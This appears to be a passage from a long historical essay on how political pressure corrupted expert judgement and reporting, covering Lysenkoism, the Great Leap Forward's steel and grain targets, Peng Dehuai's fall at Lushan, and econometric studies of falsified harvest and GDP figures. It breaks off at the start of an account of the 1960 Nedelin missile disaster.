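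Medvedev disputes the claim by some writers that Lysenko had an almost hypnotic power over Soviet leaders. He argues that the leaders influenced Lysenko, who invented evidence for what they already believed. Stalin was a convinced Lamarckian, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Anyone who knew this could predict which report would please him.

In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the party's science section, criticized Lysenko in a lecture and stressed that he was giving only his own opinion. Zhdanov was the son of a Politburo member and the husband of Stalin's daughter. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. Stalin told the Politburo that the party had no room for personal opinions, and Zhdanov wrote Stalin an apology, which Siegelbaum quotes in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*.

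Stalin decided that Lysenko should address a scientific meeting, and he edited the 49-page speech. He crossed out a section in which Lysenko called all science class-based, and wrote in the margin, "Ha-ha-ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He replaced "bourgeois" with words such as "idealistic" and "reactionary", and added a sentence in favor of the Lamarckians. He also told Lysenko to announce that the party's Central Committee had approved the text, although according to Medvedev it had not.

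About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session, which opened on July 31. Lysenko's speech took up the whole first day. Of the 56 people who spoke afterward, only eight defended genetics. The geneticists Sos Alikhanian and Anton Zhebrak warned that a ban would harm farming, and Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that geneticists had bred the valuable wheat and rye already growing on millions of hectares. Joseph Rapoport predicted that biologists would soon discover what genes are.

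The botanist Petr Zhukovskii asked for evidence, and Lysenko responded in his closing speech with tomatoes from a grafting experiment. He had grafted a variety with cut leaves and yellow fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Most seeds from the red variety's fruit grew into plants like their parent, but six plants had cut leaves, and several of those bore yellow fruit. Lysenko concluded that heredity had passed through the graft without chromosomes. Zhukovskii suspected accidental pollination. Lysenko answered that crossing the two varieties would have produced red fruit, an argument that relies on the Mendelian rules he rejected.

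However, a plant with cut leaves and yellow fruit matches the variety that Lysenko had grafted on, so a few misplaced seeds could have produced the same result. Another laboratory could have checked by repeating the graft with covered flowers and carefully labeled seed. But Lysenko had opened that speech by saying that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it", and the audience rose and applauded. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted immediately, and four more recanted later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for about ten years.

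The party began replacing people on August 9. Vasilii Nemchinov, who headed the main agricultural college in Moscow, had told the session that the chromosome theory made good sense to him as a statistician. The audience had laughed when Lysenko repeated this. Nemchinov lost his post to one of Lysenko's supporters. Konstantinov, who had measured the gain of 4 kg, was dismissed from the same college. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow State University.

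On August 23 the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Michurinism and to rebuild biology teaching around it. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists needed for experiments. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs or their rank. Ministries ordered whole laboratories and departments to close.

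The Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, gave in on August 26. In the resolution published as *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), its leaders admitted supporting "formal-genetic pseudo-science" and told biologists to "reorganize their work radically". The Academy's president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai's brother. He endorsed Lysenko in public but called it all "so sad and shameful" in his diary. In return for his public support, the party let him conduct the purge himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

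### Why correction took until the 1960s

Lysenko's position began to weaken before Stalin died. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to publish an article against Lysenko's views on how species form. But Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also believed Lysenko's promises of bigger harvests.

Khrushchev relaxed censorship and reduced repression, and in 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. Three biologists wrote it and collected the signatures. The signers included leaders of the nuclear and space programs and three future Nobel laureates in physics, Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy.

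The physicists knew less about plants than the biologists did, but they could still review Lysenko's claims independently, which few biologists could, because he controlled neither their pay nor their posts. Officials were also reluctant to punish them because they were so valuable to the state.

Besides lending their signatures, physicists gave geneticists places to work. In 1956–1957, physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories. An essay in The Point describes geneticists working under bomb designers, who labeled the research "radiation biology". The Academy also opened an institute of cytology and genetics in a new science city near Novosibirsk, where the founders hoped that distance from Moscow would bring independence, according to The New York Review of Books.

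Lysenko remained Khrushchev's adviser on farming, and criticizing him was still risky. He lost his protection only when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Genetics then returned to Soviet schools and universities, 35 years after the four specialists had asked for trials. Lysenko's supporters still kept many posts, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session led the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Medvedev's history of the affair circulated underground. After an English translation appeared, the state confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him, as *Human genetics in troubled times and places* recounts.

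### Why physics fared better

Soviet physicists also worked under Stalin, on a more urgent and more secret project, but they kept their theories. Party ideologists disliked relativity and quantum mechanics and planned a session to condemn them, but the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. According to Burda, Igor Kurchatov, who led the bomb project, warned the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that the country could forget about the bomb if it banned Einstein. Carr (2022), in *History of Soviet Genetics*, attributes to Beria the remark "Bomb first, we'll get them later." Neither anecdote is well documented, but both fit the timing.

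Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because the state needed food as badly as it needed a bomb. A postwar famine had killed about 2 million people shortly before the 1948 session. One difference is that a failed bomb test is obvious, while a poor harvest can also result from rain, frost or the farmers' work, so Lysenko always had something else to blame.

The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives another reason in an essay that von Storch (2010) published as *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* Physics already had an established theoretical tradition, while genetics and plant development were young, disputed fields where an outsider could rise more easily.

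Medvedev writes that Stalin wanted one leading authority in each science and hoped Lysenko would do for biology what Kurchatov had done for physics. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's argument that centralized appointments make results more variable. Choosing leaders this way gave physics a competent one but gave biology Lysenko, whom biologists had no way to remove.

### Which pressure did the damage

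Historians disagree about how much ideology mattered. Medvedev thinks Lamarckism naturally attracted Bolsheviks, who believed that the right conditions could change anything. Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair*, found no link between Lamarckism and Soviet Communists' ideas about people and society. In his edits, Stalin removed Lysenko's class rhetoric and strengthened the Lamarckism, which suggests that his personal beliefs about heredity mattered more than Marxist theory.

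Roll-Hansen puts more weight on wishful thinking among scientists as well as politicians. The government built research institutes so quickly that it could not keep up normal hiring standards, and it treated practical success as the test of truth. In *Wishful Science* (2008), he examines how that test shaped Soviet science policy. It worked badly as a demand for evidence when officials counted promises and press reports as success. An earlier Russian case supports the idea that scientists' own judgment mattered. A chapter in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book describes how Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky promoted a similar cure for food shortages, which was rejected.

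There are two other explanations for the 1948 ban. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov emphasize the Cold War, which turned geneticists' Western allies into a liability. Some party insiders saw a factional fight, in which Stalin's lieutenants Georgy Malenkov and Beria used the affair to bring down Yuri Zhdanov's father. Either could explain the timing of the ban, but not how Lysenko had already taken over most of the institutes by 1940.

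The demand for quick harvests best explains why the state skipped the trials in 1931, when experts could still openly ask for them. A longer deadline might have prevented that mistake. Wishful thinking helps explain why Vavilov and others encouraged Lysenko for several more years. After 1935, when the results were in and Konstantinov had published figures showing the failure, these two explanations are not enough. A longer deadline would not have saved Vavilov once officials were shooting and imprisoning critics and Lysenko was taking over the institutes that could have tested his claims.

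The case was also extreme by Soviet standards. The party settled four other scholarly disputes between 1947 and 1951, in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy, and Siegelbaum judges their outcomes less clear-cut. According to The Point's essay, other would-be Lysenkos appeared from time to time and almost always failed. Lysenko's doctrine spread through the Soviet bloc and to China, where his farming methods also took hold, but it did not wipe out good plant breeding even in the Soviet Union. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease. He credited Michurinism for it at the 1948 session and kept breeding wheat while Lysenko was in power.

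## Backyard furnaces and the Lushan conference: targets that no one could question

In China's Great Leap Forward, officials at every level of government made false claims, whereas in Lysenko's case they had come mostly from one man and his followers. The Leap was a campaign of 1958–60 to industrialize the country and collectivize its farms at great speed, and the officials were trying to meet targets set by Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, and his colleagues. By early 1959 the leaders knew that many of the figures were wrong, and they were cutting the targets. That summer, at a conference in the mountain resort of Lushan, Mao turned on colleagues who wanted the correction to go further.

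### How the steel target doubled

China made 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957. Its leaders hoped to overtake Britain within 15 years, and they kept raising the target for 1958 until it reached 10.7 million tons, as Time's *The Year of the Leap* (1958) reported. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao recalled talking about that figure in June 1958. The party announced it in August.

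The steel target for 1959 rose even faster. In May 1958 a party congress suggested 12 million tons. In June, officials from eastern China set a target of 6 million tons for their region alone, more than the whole country had made in 1957, and other regions raised their targets too. The national target eventually reached 30 million tons. The metallurgy ministry had based its proposals on the capacity of its steelmaking equipment, with little attention to ore, coal or railways. The State Planning Commission used the ministry's numbers as the basis for the national plan.

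People who doubted the target of 30 million tons of steel risked being told that their political standpoint was wrong. Early in 1959, when the target had been cut to 20 million tons, an economic newsletter listed the obstacles to reaching it. Officials criticized the newsletter, and the people responsible for it reportedly had to make self-criticisms.

Experts had already learned to be careful. In 1957 the party had run a campaign against "rightists", its label for people it considered hostile to socialism. The party demoted or fired engineers and economists who warned about the predictable results of its policies, as the historian Donald Wagner explains in *The Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel, 1958–60*. Even the premier, Zhou Enlai, had come under attack for trying to slow growth in 1956. In April 1959 Mao himself wrote to officials throughout the country that subordinates had told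 many of their lies because their superiors forced them to.

Much of the work fell to the new people's communes. By the fall of 1958 there were about 23,500 of them, averaging 5,000 households each, and they ran local industry as well as farming, according to Country Studies' *The Great Leap Forward, 1958-60*. An official magazine reported 50,000 small steelworks at the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 in mid-September. Mao then visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province, was impressed, and called on everyone to make iron.

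Mao later said that 90 million people had taken part in the backyard furnace campaign. The research group MacroPolo (2018) puts the number at about 100 million, compared with fewer than four million steelworkers before the Leap. The number of furnaces was a poor guide to the amount of iron produced. Hunan province built more than 50,000 furnaces, but over 20,000 of them were never lit.

### Why so much of the iron was useless

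A blast furnace burns coke or charcoal in a strong draft of air. Carbon monoxide from the fire removes oxygen from the ore, and limestone combines with the waste rock to form slag, which floats on the liquid iron. The iron absorbs about 4 percent carbon from the fuel, which makes it brittle. To turn this pig iron into steel, workers have to burn out most of the carbon. If the furnace is too cool, the iron doesn't separate properly from the slag and comes out as a lump of metal mixed with stone.

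Sulfur is harder to deal with. It passes from coal into the iron and forms a compound that melts before the rest of the metal, so steel with too much sulfur cracks when workers roll or forge it hot. Chen Yun, a senior economic official, said in May 1959 that 70 to 80 percent of the sulfur in the poor metal came from coal that had not been washed properly (Chen 2020, *Selected Works of Chen Yun*). Charcoal contains very little sulfur, but making enough of it would have destroyed forests.

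Many people fed their furnaces with household iron. The catalog note for Tian and Zhu's 1958 propaganda poster *Blast furnaces rise in level ground releasing red rays everywhere* describes people melting cutlery and tools into metal that was usually too poor to use. If a village melts 100 kg of pots and tools and loses 10 kg in the slag, it can report 90 kg of output, even though the country has 10 kg less iron and the village has lost its pots and tools.

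A count in tons did not distinguish this metal from iron made in a modern plant. In August 1959, Zhou Enlai published separate figures that put pig iron output for 1958 at 13.69 million tons, of which modern plants had made 9.5 million. This total excluded another 4 to 5 million tons that were fit only for simple farm tools. So about half of the small furnaces' output was useless for making steel. The state had paid about 4 billion yuan in subsidies for small-scale iron, when an industrial worker earned around 50 yuan a month.

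### Furnaces that worked

*Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (Wagner, 2011) describes the mass campaign, in which peasants made iron in their backyards, as an almost total failure that lasted only a few months at the end of 1958. The usual story is that it lasted for the whole of the Leap. Small industrial plants, which used traditional furnaces or scaled-down modern ones, mattered much more and made about 4 million tons of pig iron in 1958.

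These plants had a sensible origin. China's railways could not supply many giant steelworks, so the metallurgy ministry designed small modern furnaces, typically of 50 to 80 cubic metres. An engineering conference in June 1957 recommended building them to suit local needs. Ironworkers in Sichuan and Hunan also knew how to run large traditional furnaces, and people in poor mountain areas such as Dabieshan had never stopped using furnaces of about 0.4 cubic metres.

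The small furnaces were harder to run than they looked. An operator had to judge the fire by its sounds, smells and colors, which took a long apprenticeship to learn. A propaganda magazine reported that one Dabieshan commune built several hundred furnaces in 1958 and made 700 tons of pig iron and 100 tons of steel. Wagner finds the magazine's technical details convincing enough to believe that the steel was quite good. He also suspects that much of the iron that lay rusting for years was usable but that nobody could transport it.

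The technique could therefore work when skilled people used it, but the mass campaign gave it to people without the skill, and the wider Leap removed many of the checks that might have caught their mistakes. Late in 1958, Chen told a conference on construction that officials had abolished rules needed to ensure quality, and that workers checking each other's work could not replace specialist inspectors. He wanted builders to keep steel made from inferior iron out of important structures, and to delay work if they had no sound materials.

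Chen also warned that accidents on one ministry's building sites had caused 318 casualties that year, up from 132 the year before. The rate per worker had hardly changed, because the ministry's construction workforce had grown from about 500,000 to 1.2 million. However, the count left out everyone hurt in structural collapses, where bad materials would do the most harm.

Outside inspectors sometimes found the truth. A team from Beijing visited several counties in Henan province that had claimed record iron output, and found poor quality and unreliable figures. The team was independent of Henan and reported its findings to the party's Central Committee, but the report then reached the Henan leaders it criticized, who were furious and had strong reasons to reject it.

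The steel drive is an imperfect analogy for research. It was a political and economic campaign that used a very old technology, and no scientific theory depended on it. Counties and communes also ran much of it. Thousands of communes could have tried different methods and copied the best, much as Nelson's air force would test several prototypes. But they all had to satisfy the same superiors, who wanted tonnage, so a commune that reported its failure honestly would only have looked worse than its neighbors.

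### A harvest on paper

Claims about grain were even further from the truth. Time reported an official forecast of 350 million tons for 1958, 90 percent more than the year before. At a leaders' meeting in Wuchang late that year, some wanted to announce as much as 500 million tons. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, said there was not that much grain, and another leader complained that Peng doubted everything. Mao chose to announce 375 million. By July 1959 the agriculture minister had reduced the figure to 240 million. Later checks put the harvest at about 200 million tons, only 2.5 percent more than in 1957.

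After the Wuchang meeting, Peng toured Hunan. At an exhibition in one county, he discovered that the organizers had switched the harvest figures for 1957 and 1958, making 1958 appear the larger. A disabled veteran secretly handed him a poem about grain lying in the fields while the young and strong were away making steel.

The state planned to collect 60 million tons of grain, which was 16 percent of the harvest it had announced but about 30 percent of the real one. Peng sent a telegram saying that the state could safely take only 45 million.

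The false figures also harmed the towns. Chen wrote in April 1959 that people had eaten too much after the harvest because the estimate was too high. Grain sales were still rising, reserves were falling and shortages were widespread. Millions of people died in the famine of 1959–62, and economists have since tried to measure how much false reporting contributed to it.

### The correction that Mao allowed

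In the first half of 1959 the leadership was correcting some of these errors. At a meeting in Shanghai that spring, Mao praised Chen for having opposed publishing the grain figure and said that one person sometimes holds the truth. He also urged officials to imitate Hai Rui, who had dared to criticize a Ming emperor. The Shanghai meeting set the 1959 steel target at 16.5 million tons, and party leaders then asked Chen's economic group to find a figure that industry could reliably reach.

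Chen worked backward from 13 million tons of steel, which would take 20 million tons of pig iron. Each ton of iron needed 1.5 tons of coke, and each ton of coke needed 1.5 tons of washed coal, so the country would have to wash 45 million tons of coal. Mechanized plants could wash 25 million, which left 20 million for people to wash by traditional methods. After similar calculations for ore, firebricks and transport, Chen concluded that 13 million tons of steel was possible with great effort.

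The leadership adopted a target of 13 million tons, less than half the figure that people had recently been afraid to question. So a central program under heavy political pressure could correct a very large error. But Chen was answering a question his superiors had asked, he presented his conclusions as preliminary opinions, and he blamed nobody for the earlier targets.

### What happened at Lushan

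The Lushan conference began in early July 1959 with relaxed discussions in small groups. One participant, who wrote Time's *No Dissent*, had expected the leaders to amend their radical policies. Officials drafted a summary that admitted economic imbalances and exaggerated reports, and that told party members not to be afraid to talk about faults. Even this draft proposed that industry grow by about 20 percent in 1960.

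Peng had recently learned that people in Gansu province were desperately short of food and had arranged for the army to help transport grain to stricken areas. On July 12 he went to talk to Mao privately, but Mao was asleep. Two days later Peng sent him a letter instead.

Peng began by praising the Leap's achievements. He wrote that the small furnaces had wasted labor and money and had brought both losses and gains. He said that exaggeration had spread to every region and department, and that "petit-bourgeois fanaticism" had led the party into errors. The phrase was an insult in Marxist language, but Peng said that he too had been carried away. He also wrote that putting politics first could not replace economic laws.

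Mao had the letter printed and distributed to the conference. Several ministers and provincial leaders praised its spirit, often while objecting to its wording. Others, including the party secretary of Gansu, defended the Leap. He said his province's harvest had risen by 41 percent and that only seven counties were really short of grain, mainly because of bad management.

On July 21, Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister who had once led the party, spoke for three hours in support of Peng. Mao often told officials to speak up without fear of execution. Zhang answered that people are always afraid of execution, so leaders had to create an atmosphere in which subordinates dared to disagree. His opponents later had the speech analyzed by a secretary, who counted 39 uses of the word "but". Peng, meanwhile, asked for his letter back, saying he had written it in a hurry.

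Mao replied on July 23 to his critics, who included the defense minister. He accepted the main responsibility for the steel target and for sending 90 million people to meet it, and he said that people could contradict the chairman. But he also said the critics were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists", and he thought it significant that they had mentioned the losses before the gains. He said that if the army would not follow him, he would go to the countryside and raise another one.

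At the Central Committee meeting that followed, Mao compared the high targets to a Buddhist idol that the party had made for itself and now had to break. Yet in the same speech, published as *Talk At The 8th Plenary Session Of The CPC 8th Central Committee* (1959), he said the problem had shifted from the left to the right. The party had already corrected its mistakes, he argued, so people who kept demanding corrections were attacking the party.

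### How advice became disloyalty

Mao's argument left no safe way to say that the corrections had not gone far enough. He could agree with a critic about the facts and still treat the criticism as proof of bad intentions. Because he had publicly taken responsibility for the steel target, it was hard to criticize the policy without criticizing him. Once others supported Peng's letter, Mao could present them as a faction and warn of a split in the party.

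In a January 1962 speech, translated by Schoenhals and Stone in *More Edited Records* (1990), the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, admitted that quite a few points in Peng's letter were factually correct and that a Politburo member was entitled to write to the chairman. He said others who had made similar points "had a right to say these things", because they had not organized a clique. Liu said Peng's offense was belonging to an old conspiracy with foreign connections and wanting to take over the party.

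Peng had met Soviet leaders, and he and Mao had quarreled before, but this does not establish a plot. Schoenhals and Stone found insufficient evidence for the alleged foreign conspiracy, and they point out that most scholars reject Liu's account of an earlier conspiracy. A CIA study also treated policy disputes as central to the struggle. Even if Peng had been plotting, his warnings about grain and steel would still have needed an answer.

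Peng lost his power but technically stayed on the Central Committee, according to the introductory note to Mao's *On Inner-Party Struggle*. In September he wrote a letter of self-criticism. In *Comment On P’eng Te-huai’s Letter Of 9 September* (1959), Mao welcomed the letter and ordered copies sent to party organizations at every level, down to local branches. Local officials who had never heard the arguments at Lushan could read that the defense minister had given in.

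The draft summary, which advised speaking honestly about faults, was abandoned. Liu had hoped to issue it even after Mao's speech, but the aide he consulted thought it was no longer possible. In October the vice-premier Li Fuchun told a congress of model workers that the call to oppose the right had set off a new production drive, and that output at many enterprises was rising day by day. The title of his report, *高举党的总路线的红旗,为社会主义建设事业的继续跃进而奋斗* (1959), called for the leap to continue.

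The campaign also reached scientific publications. In November a geology journal reprinted *满腔热情地对待群众运动* (1959), an article on greeting mass movements with enthusiasm. It described right opportunists as people who saw only a movement's faults and exaggerated them. An inspector whose job was to look for bad iron could easily fit that description.

Peng died after Red Guards persecuted him during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966. When a state publisher issued his memoirs in the 1980s, the editors called the charges against him "incredible".

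## Statistical studies of false reporting under political pressure

Peng Dehuai's downfall shows what could happen to a critic, but not how much the fear of such punishment changed other officials' reports, because they all lived under the same leader. The pressure on them varied by place, however, so researchers can check whether reports were less accurate where it was stronger. The campaign against rightists had a few dozen victims in some counties and hundreds in others, and some provincial leaders had more to gain from a promotion than others did.

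### Quotas that took too much

Most of this research concerns China's famine of 1959–61. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) calculates that the countryside had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state collected its share of the 1959 harvest. This was almost three times the paper's threshold of 804 calories for preventing mass deaths, so some places must have had far less food than others.

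Meng and colleagues then compared 19 provinces. Harvest figures from the Great Leap Forward are unreliable, so they estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population. In ordinary years, growing more food per head made no clear difference to a province's death rate. During the famine, the provinces that grew more food per head had higher death rates. They also examined 511 counties in the 1990 census, where severe famine shows up as a shortage of people born in the famine years. Again, the counties best suited to growing grain had suffered most.

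Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and did not lower it when the crop failed. Suppose two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food a year. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136. To give everyone the same amount on average, the state takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year to feed the city. In a normal year A keeps 144 tons and B keeps 141. In a bad year B keeps 107, but A keeps 94 and goes hungry, although the country has 336 tons, enough to give each region and the city 112.

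To measure the effect of rigid quotas, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest the government would have expected from each province by projecting forward from the harvest two years earlier. Death rates rose as actual harvests fell further below these expectations. The researchers concluded that the quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

The rigid quota was meant to discourage false reports. Local leaders had often understated their harvests to keep grain, or overstated them to win favor, and they had less reason to lie if the quota didn't depend on that year's report. A government that distrusts its subordinates' reports may therefore sensibly ignore them when it sets quotas, but then it can't respond when the reports are true.

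The estimate can't distinguish a rigid rule from ignorance. Grain collection would have followed the same pattern if leaders could have lowered the quotas but didn't know they needed to.

### What Beijing knew

In a preliminary draft, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that ignorance was the main problem. They list the 1958 harvests reported by 22 provinces, all of them too high. Jilin exaggerated by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

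Mao's government allowed for some exaggeration in harvest reports, but its estimates were still about twice the real figure. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tons, already reduced to correct for false reports, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, by contrast, a sensible boss corrects for flattery and is right on average.

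Nobody can directly observe what officials knew in 1959, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what the officials did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, but in 1958 it handed provincial officials the decision of how much to send back to hungry villages. The table shows how both amounts changed for every 100 tons a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Change in grain leaving the province (tons) | Change in grain returned to villages (tons) |
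|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Beijing's grain procurement system could adjust to crop losses. After the floods of 1954 and 1956, it took much less grain from the provinces that had lost crops. In 1959 and 1960, however, it made no measurable allowance for bad harvests. Provincial officials knew about the shortage but did not report it. They were already sending extra grain to the villages, often taking it from local granaries without telling Beijing.

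Other decisions suggest that the leaders believed they had plenty of grain. Net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tons in 1959. Farmers planted grain on about 10 percent less land that year, after Mao had worried about a surplus and proposed resting the soil.

Still, a government that knew about the famine and refused to admit it might have acted the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on the peasants' support and that he reversed most of his policies once he accepted the facts. But they also mention a few reports of shortages that reached Beijing in 1959. The leaders told local officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later those officials replied that they had. Chen Yun had also written about widespread shortages in April 1959. The leaders seem more likely to have badly underestimated the famine than to have known nothing about it.

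Fan and colleagues also weaken the case that rigid quotas were an independent cause. From 1958 the state based quotas on estimates of the coming harvest, which local officials were inflating. A more flexible rule that adjusted quotas to reported harvests would have helped only if the reports were roughly true, and it could have made things worse. Shandong harvested 12.3 million tons in 1958 but reported 50 million. If the state had taken a fifth of the reported harvest, it would have collected 10 million tons, more than 80 percent of the real crop.

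### Ambition and fear

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) proposed that officials exaggerated because they wanted promotion. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternates, who ranked lower. An alternate could gain much status and privilege by becoming a full member, while a full member had little chance of rising to the Politburo. Kung and Chen found that excessive grain collection was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternates, and that the leader's rank explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

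Other scholars relied on this result for years, and Meng and colleagues treated it as a complement to their own. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that it might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) compared alternates and full members who ranked close to the dividing line and should otherwise have been much alike. The gap in grain collection between them was three times the average gap. This supports the theory, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, so it is not an independent check.

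The evidence about fear is better. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares the number of people purged as rightists in 1,389 counties in 1957–58 with how much grain the state left in each county and how many people died there. He and Wu estimate that a county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile) was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 (the 25th percentile) to be left with less than 165 kg of grain per person a year, which is barely enough to live on. They estimate that its death rate during the Leap was about 8 percent higher. Officials in counties with more victims were also more likely to exaggerate their harvests, and they exaggerated more.

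He and Wu found no sign that the purge had led to more turnover among county party secretaries, so fear among surviving officials is a better explanation than the appointment of zealots. Before 1957, grain collection and death rates had followed similar trends in heavily and lightly purged counties. The main weakness is that the purge figures come from official county histories. A third of the counties in the data have no figure, and censors may have removed some of the missing figures. The estimates come from a 2025 draft of *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, which *Comparative Political Studies* published in 2026.

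An increase of 8 percent is modest for such a famine. It would raise the death rate from about 26 to 28 per thousand, compared with a normal rate of 10 to 13. Meng and colleagues found that political zeal explained little, but they had data on it for only 17 provinces and might easily have missed an effect of this size. However, a comparison between counties measures only the effect of having more purge victims than other counties. If the campaign frightened every official in China to some extent, the estimate would not include the effect of that shared fear.

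Local officials still had some choice. *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023) found that significantly fewer people died in counties run by officials from the area, who collected grain more flexibly than outsiders did. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2011) used county data to argue against blaming the deaths squarely on Mao and the party leadership, although it accepted that their zealotry contributed significantly.

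### Growth figures and light seen from space

China under Mao was an extreme case. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tests whether authoritarian governments exaggerate more generally by comparing countries' official growth figures with night-time light recorded by satellites. Growing economies usually give off more light, and satellite images are harder for governments to manipulate than their own accounts. Martinez measured how authoritarian each country was using Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. In his version of the scale, higher scores mean less freedom, and countries above 4 count as not free.

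Martinez's estimate depends on the ratio of official growth to growth in light. Suppose this ratio is 0.3 in the freest countries, which score 0, so that a 10 percent increase in light goes with 3 percent official growth. Martinez found that the ratio rises by about 0.022 for each point on the scale. In a country with a score of 5 it would be 0.3 + 5 × 0.022 = 0.41, so the same increase in light would go with 4.1 percent official growth. If light tracks real growth equally well in both countries, the extra 1.1 points are exaggeration, and the government has overstated its growth by 37 percent. The starting ratio of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the result is close to Martinez's own estimate that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. After 20 years at these rates, the less free country's economy would have grown by 81 percent, while its government would have reported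 123 percent.

An automated rerun of the analysis in *Martinez (2022)* produced 0.0216, compared with the original figure of 0.022. That confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation, because the relationship between light and growth might differ in autocracies. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that differences in industry, urbanization, electrification and statistical capacity could not explain the pattern. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. There is no obvious reason for the relationship between light and growth to change before an election, so deliberate exaggeration is the more plausible explanation.

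However, satellites can't show who exaggerated. A president who knows the true figure may publish a better one to impress foreign lenders, but the government can still correct its mistakes. Error correction is at risk when statisticians deceive the president. In its summary of Martinez's research, the Becker Friedman Institute says the Soviet state executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results. The executions gave other Soviet statisticians good reason to report the numbers the leadership wanted.

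### From harvests to hazards

Rigid quotas help explain why people starved in the most productive regions, but not why all 22 provinces exaggerated their harvests. Officials' incentives explain that better. The evidence that fear of punishment made officials exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that hope of promotion did, which now rests on a disputed article and a follow-up by one of its authors. Exaggeration is more common in autocracies, but Martinez found that it also varies with the reward for exaggerating and the chance of getting away with it, both of which can change within any country or organization.

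All these studies concern output figures, not safety reports. Every province had to report a harvest, so a dishonest official had to invent a number, which researchers could later compare with the real one. An engineer can usually hide a hazard by saying nothing. To apply these results to safety reports, we have to assume that reporting a hazard is about as risky for an engineer as reporting a poor harvest was for a county official, and that superiors can't soon learn about the hazard another way.

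Both assumptions will hold in only some programs. An engineer who has to stand next to the machine during a test has a strong reason to speak up, which an official with a secure food ration lacked. But a hidden hazard may be harder to discover than a missing harvest, because it may do no harm for years. A comparison like Martinez's would need an independent count of hazards to compare with official reports. Hospital records of injured miners might provide one for mines, but outsiders may have no such evidence about a secret weapons program until there is an explosion.

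## Accident inquiries: the Nedelin disaster and the Challenger launch

On October 24, 1960, a Soviet nuclear missile exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and killed around a hundred people. Among them was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces and was in charge of the test. On January 28, 1986, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Before both accidents, people with relevant expertise objected and their superiors overruled them. Most of the evidence about Baikonur comes from memoirs and documents that appeared decades later and often disagree. By contrast, an American commission was questioning the managers responsible for Challenger within a month of the accident.

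### A missile that nobody could unload

The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, took many hours to prepare because it burned liquid oxygen, which crews could not store in its tanks. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau designed the R-16 to be ready much faster. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, the R-16 used nitric acid and a fuel called UDMH, which could stay in the missile for days. The two liquids ignite on contact and eat away at the seals in pumps and valves.

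Shortly before launch, small explosive charges burst the thin membranes that kept the liquids away from the engines. After that the missile had to fly within two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. In an account published by KPI, a university in Kyiv, the Baikonur veteran O. S. Boltenko puts the limit at one day. The crew had no procedure for draining the tanks. A drained missile would also have had to go back to the factory for new seals, and preparing another missile would have taken at least a month.

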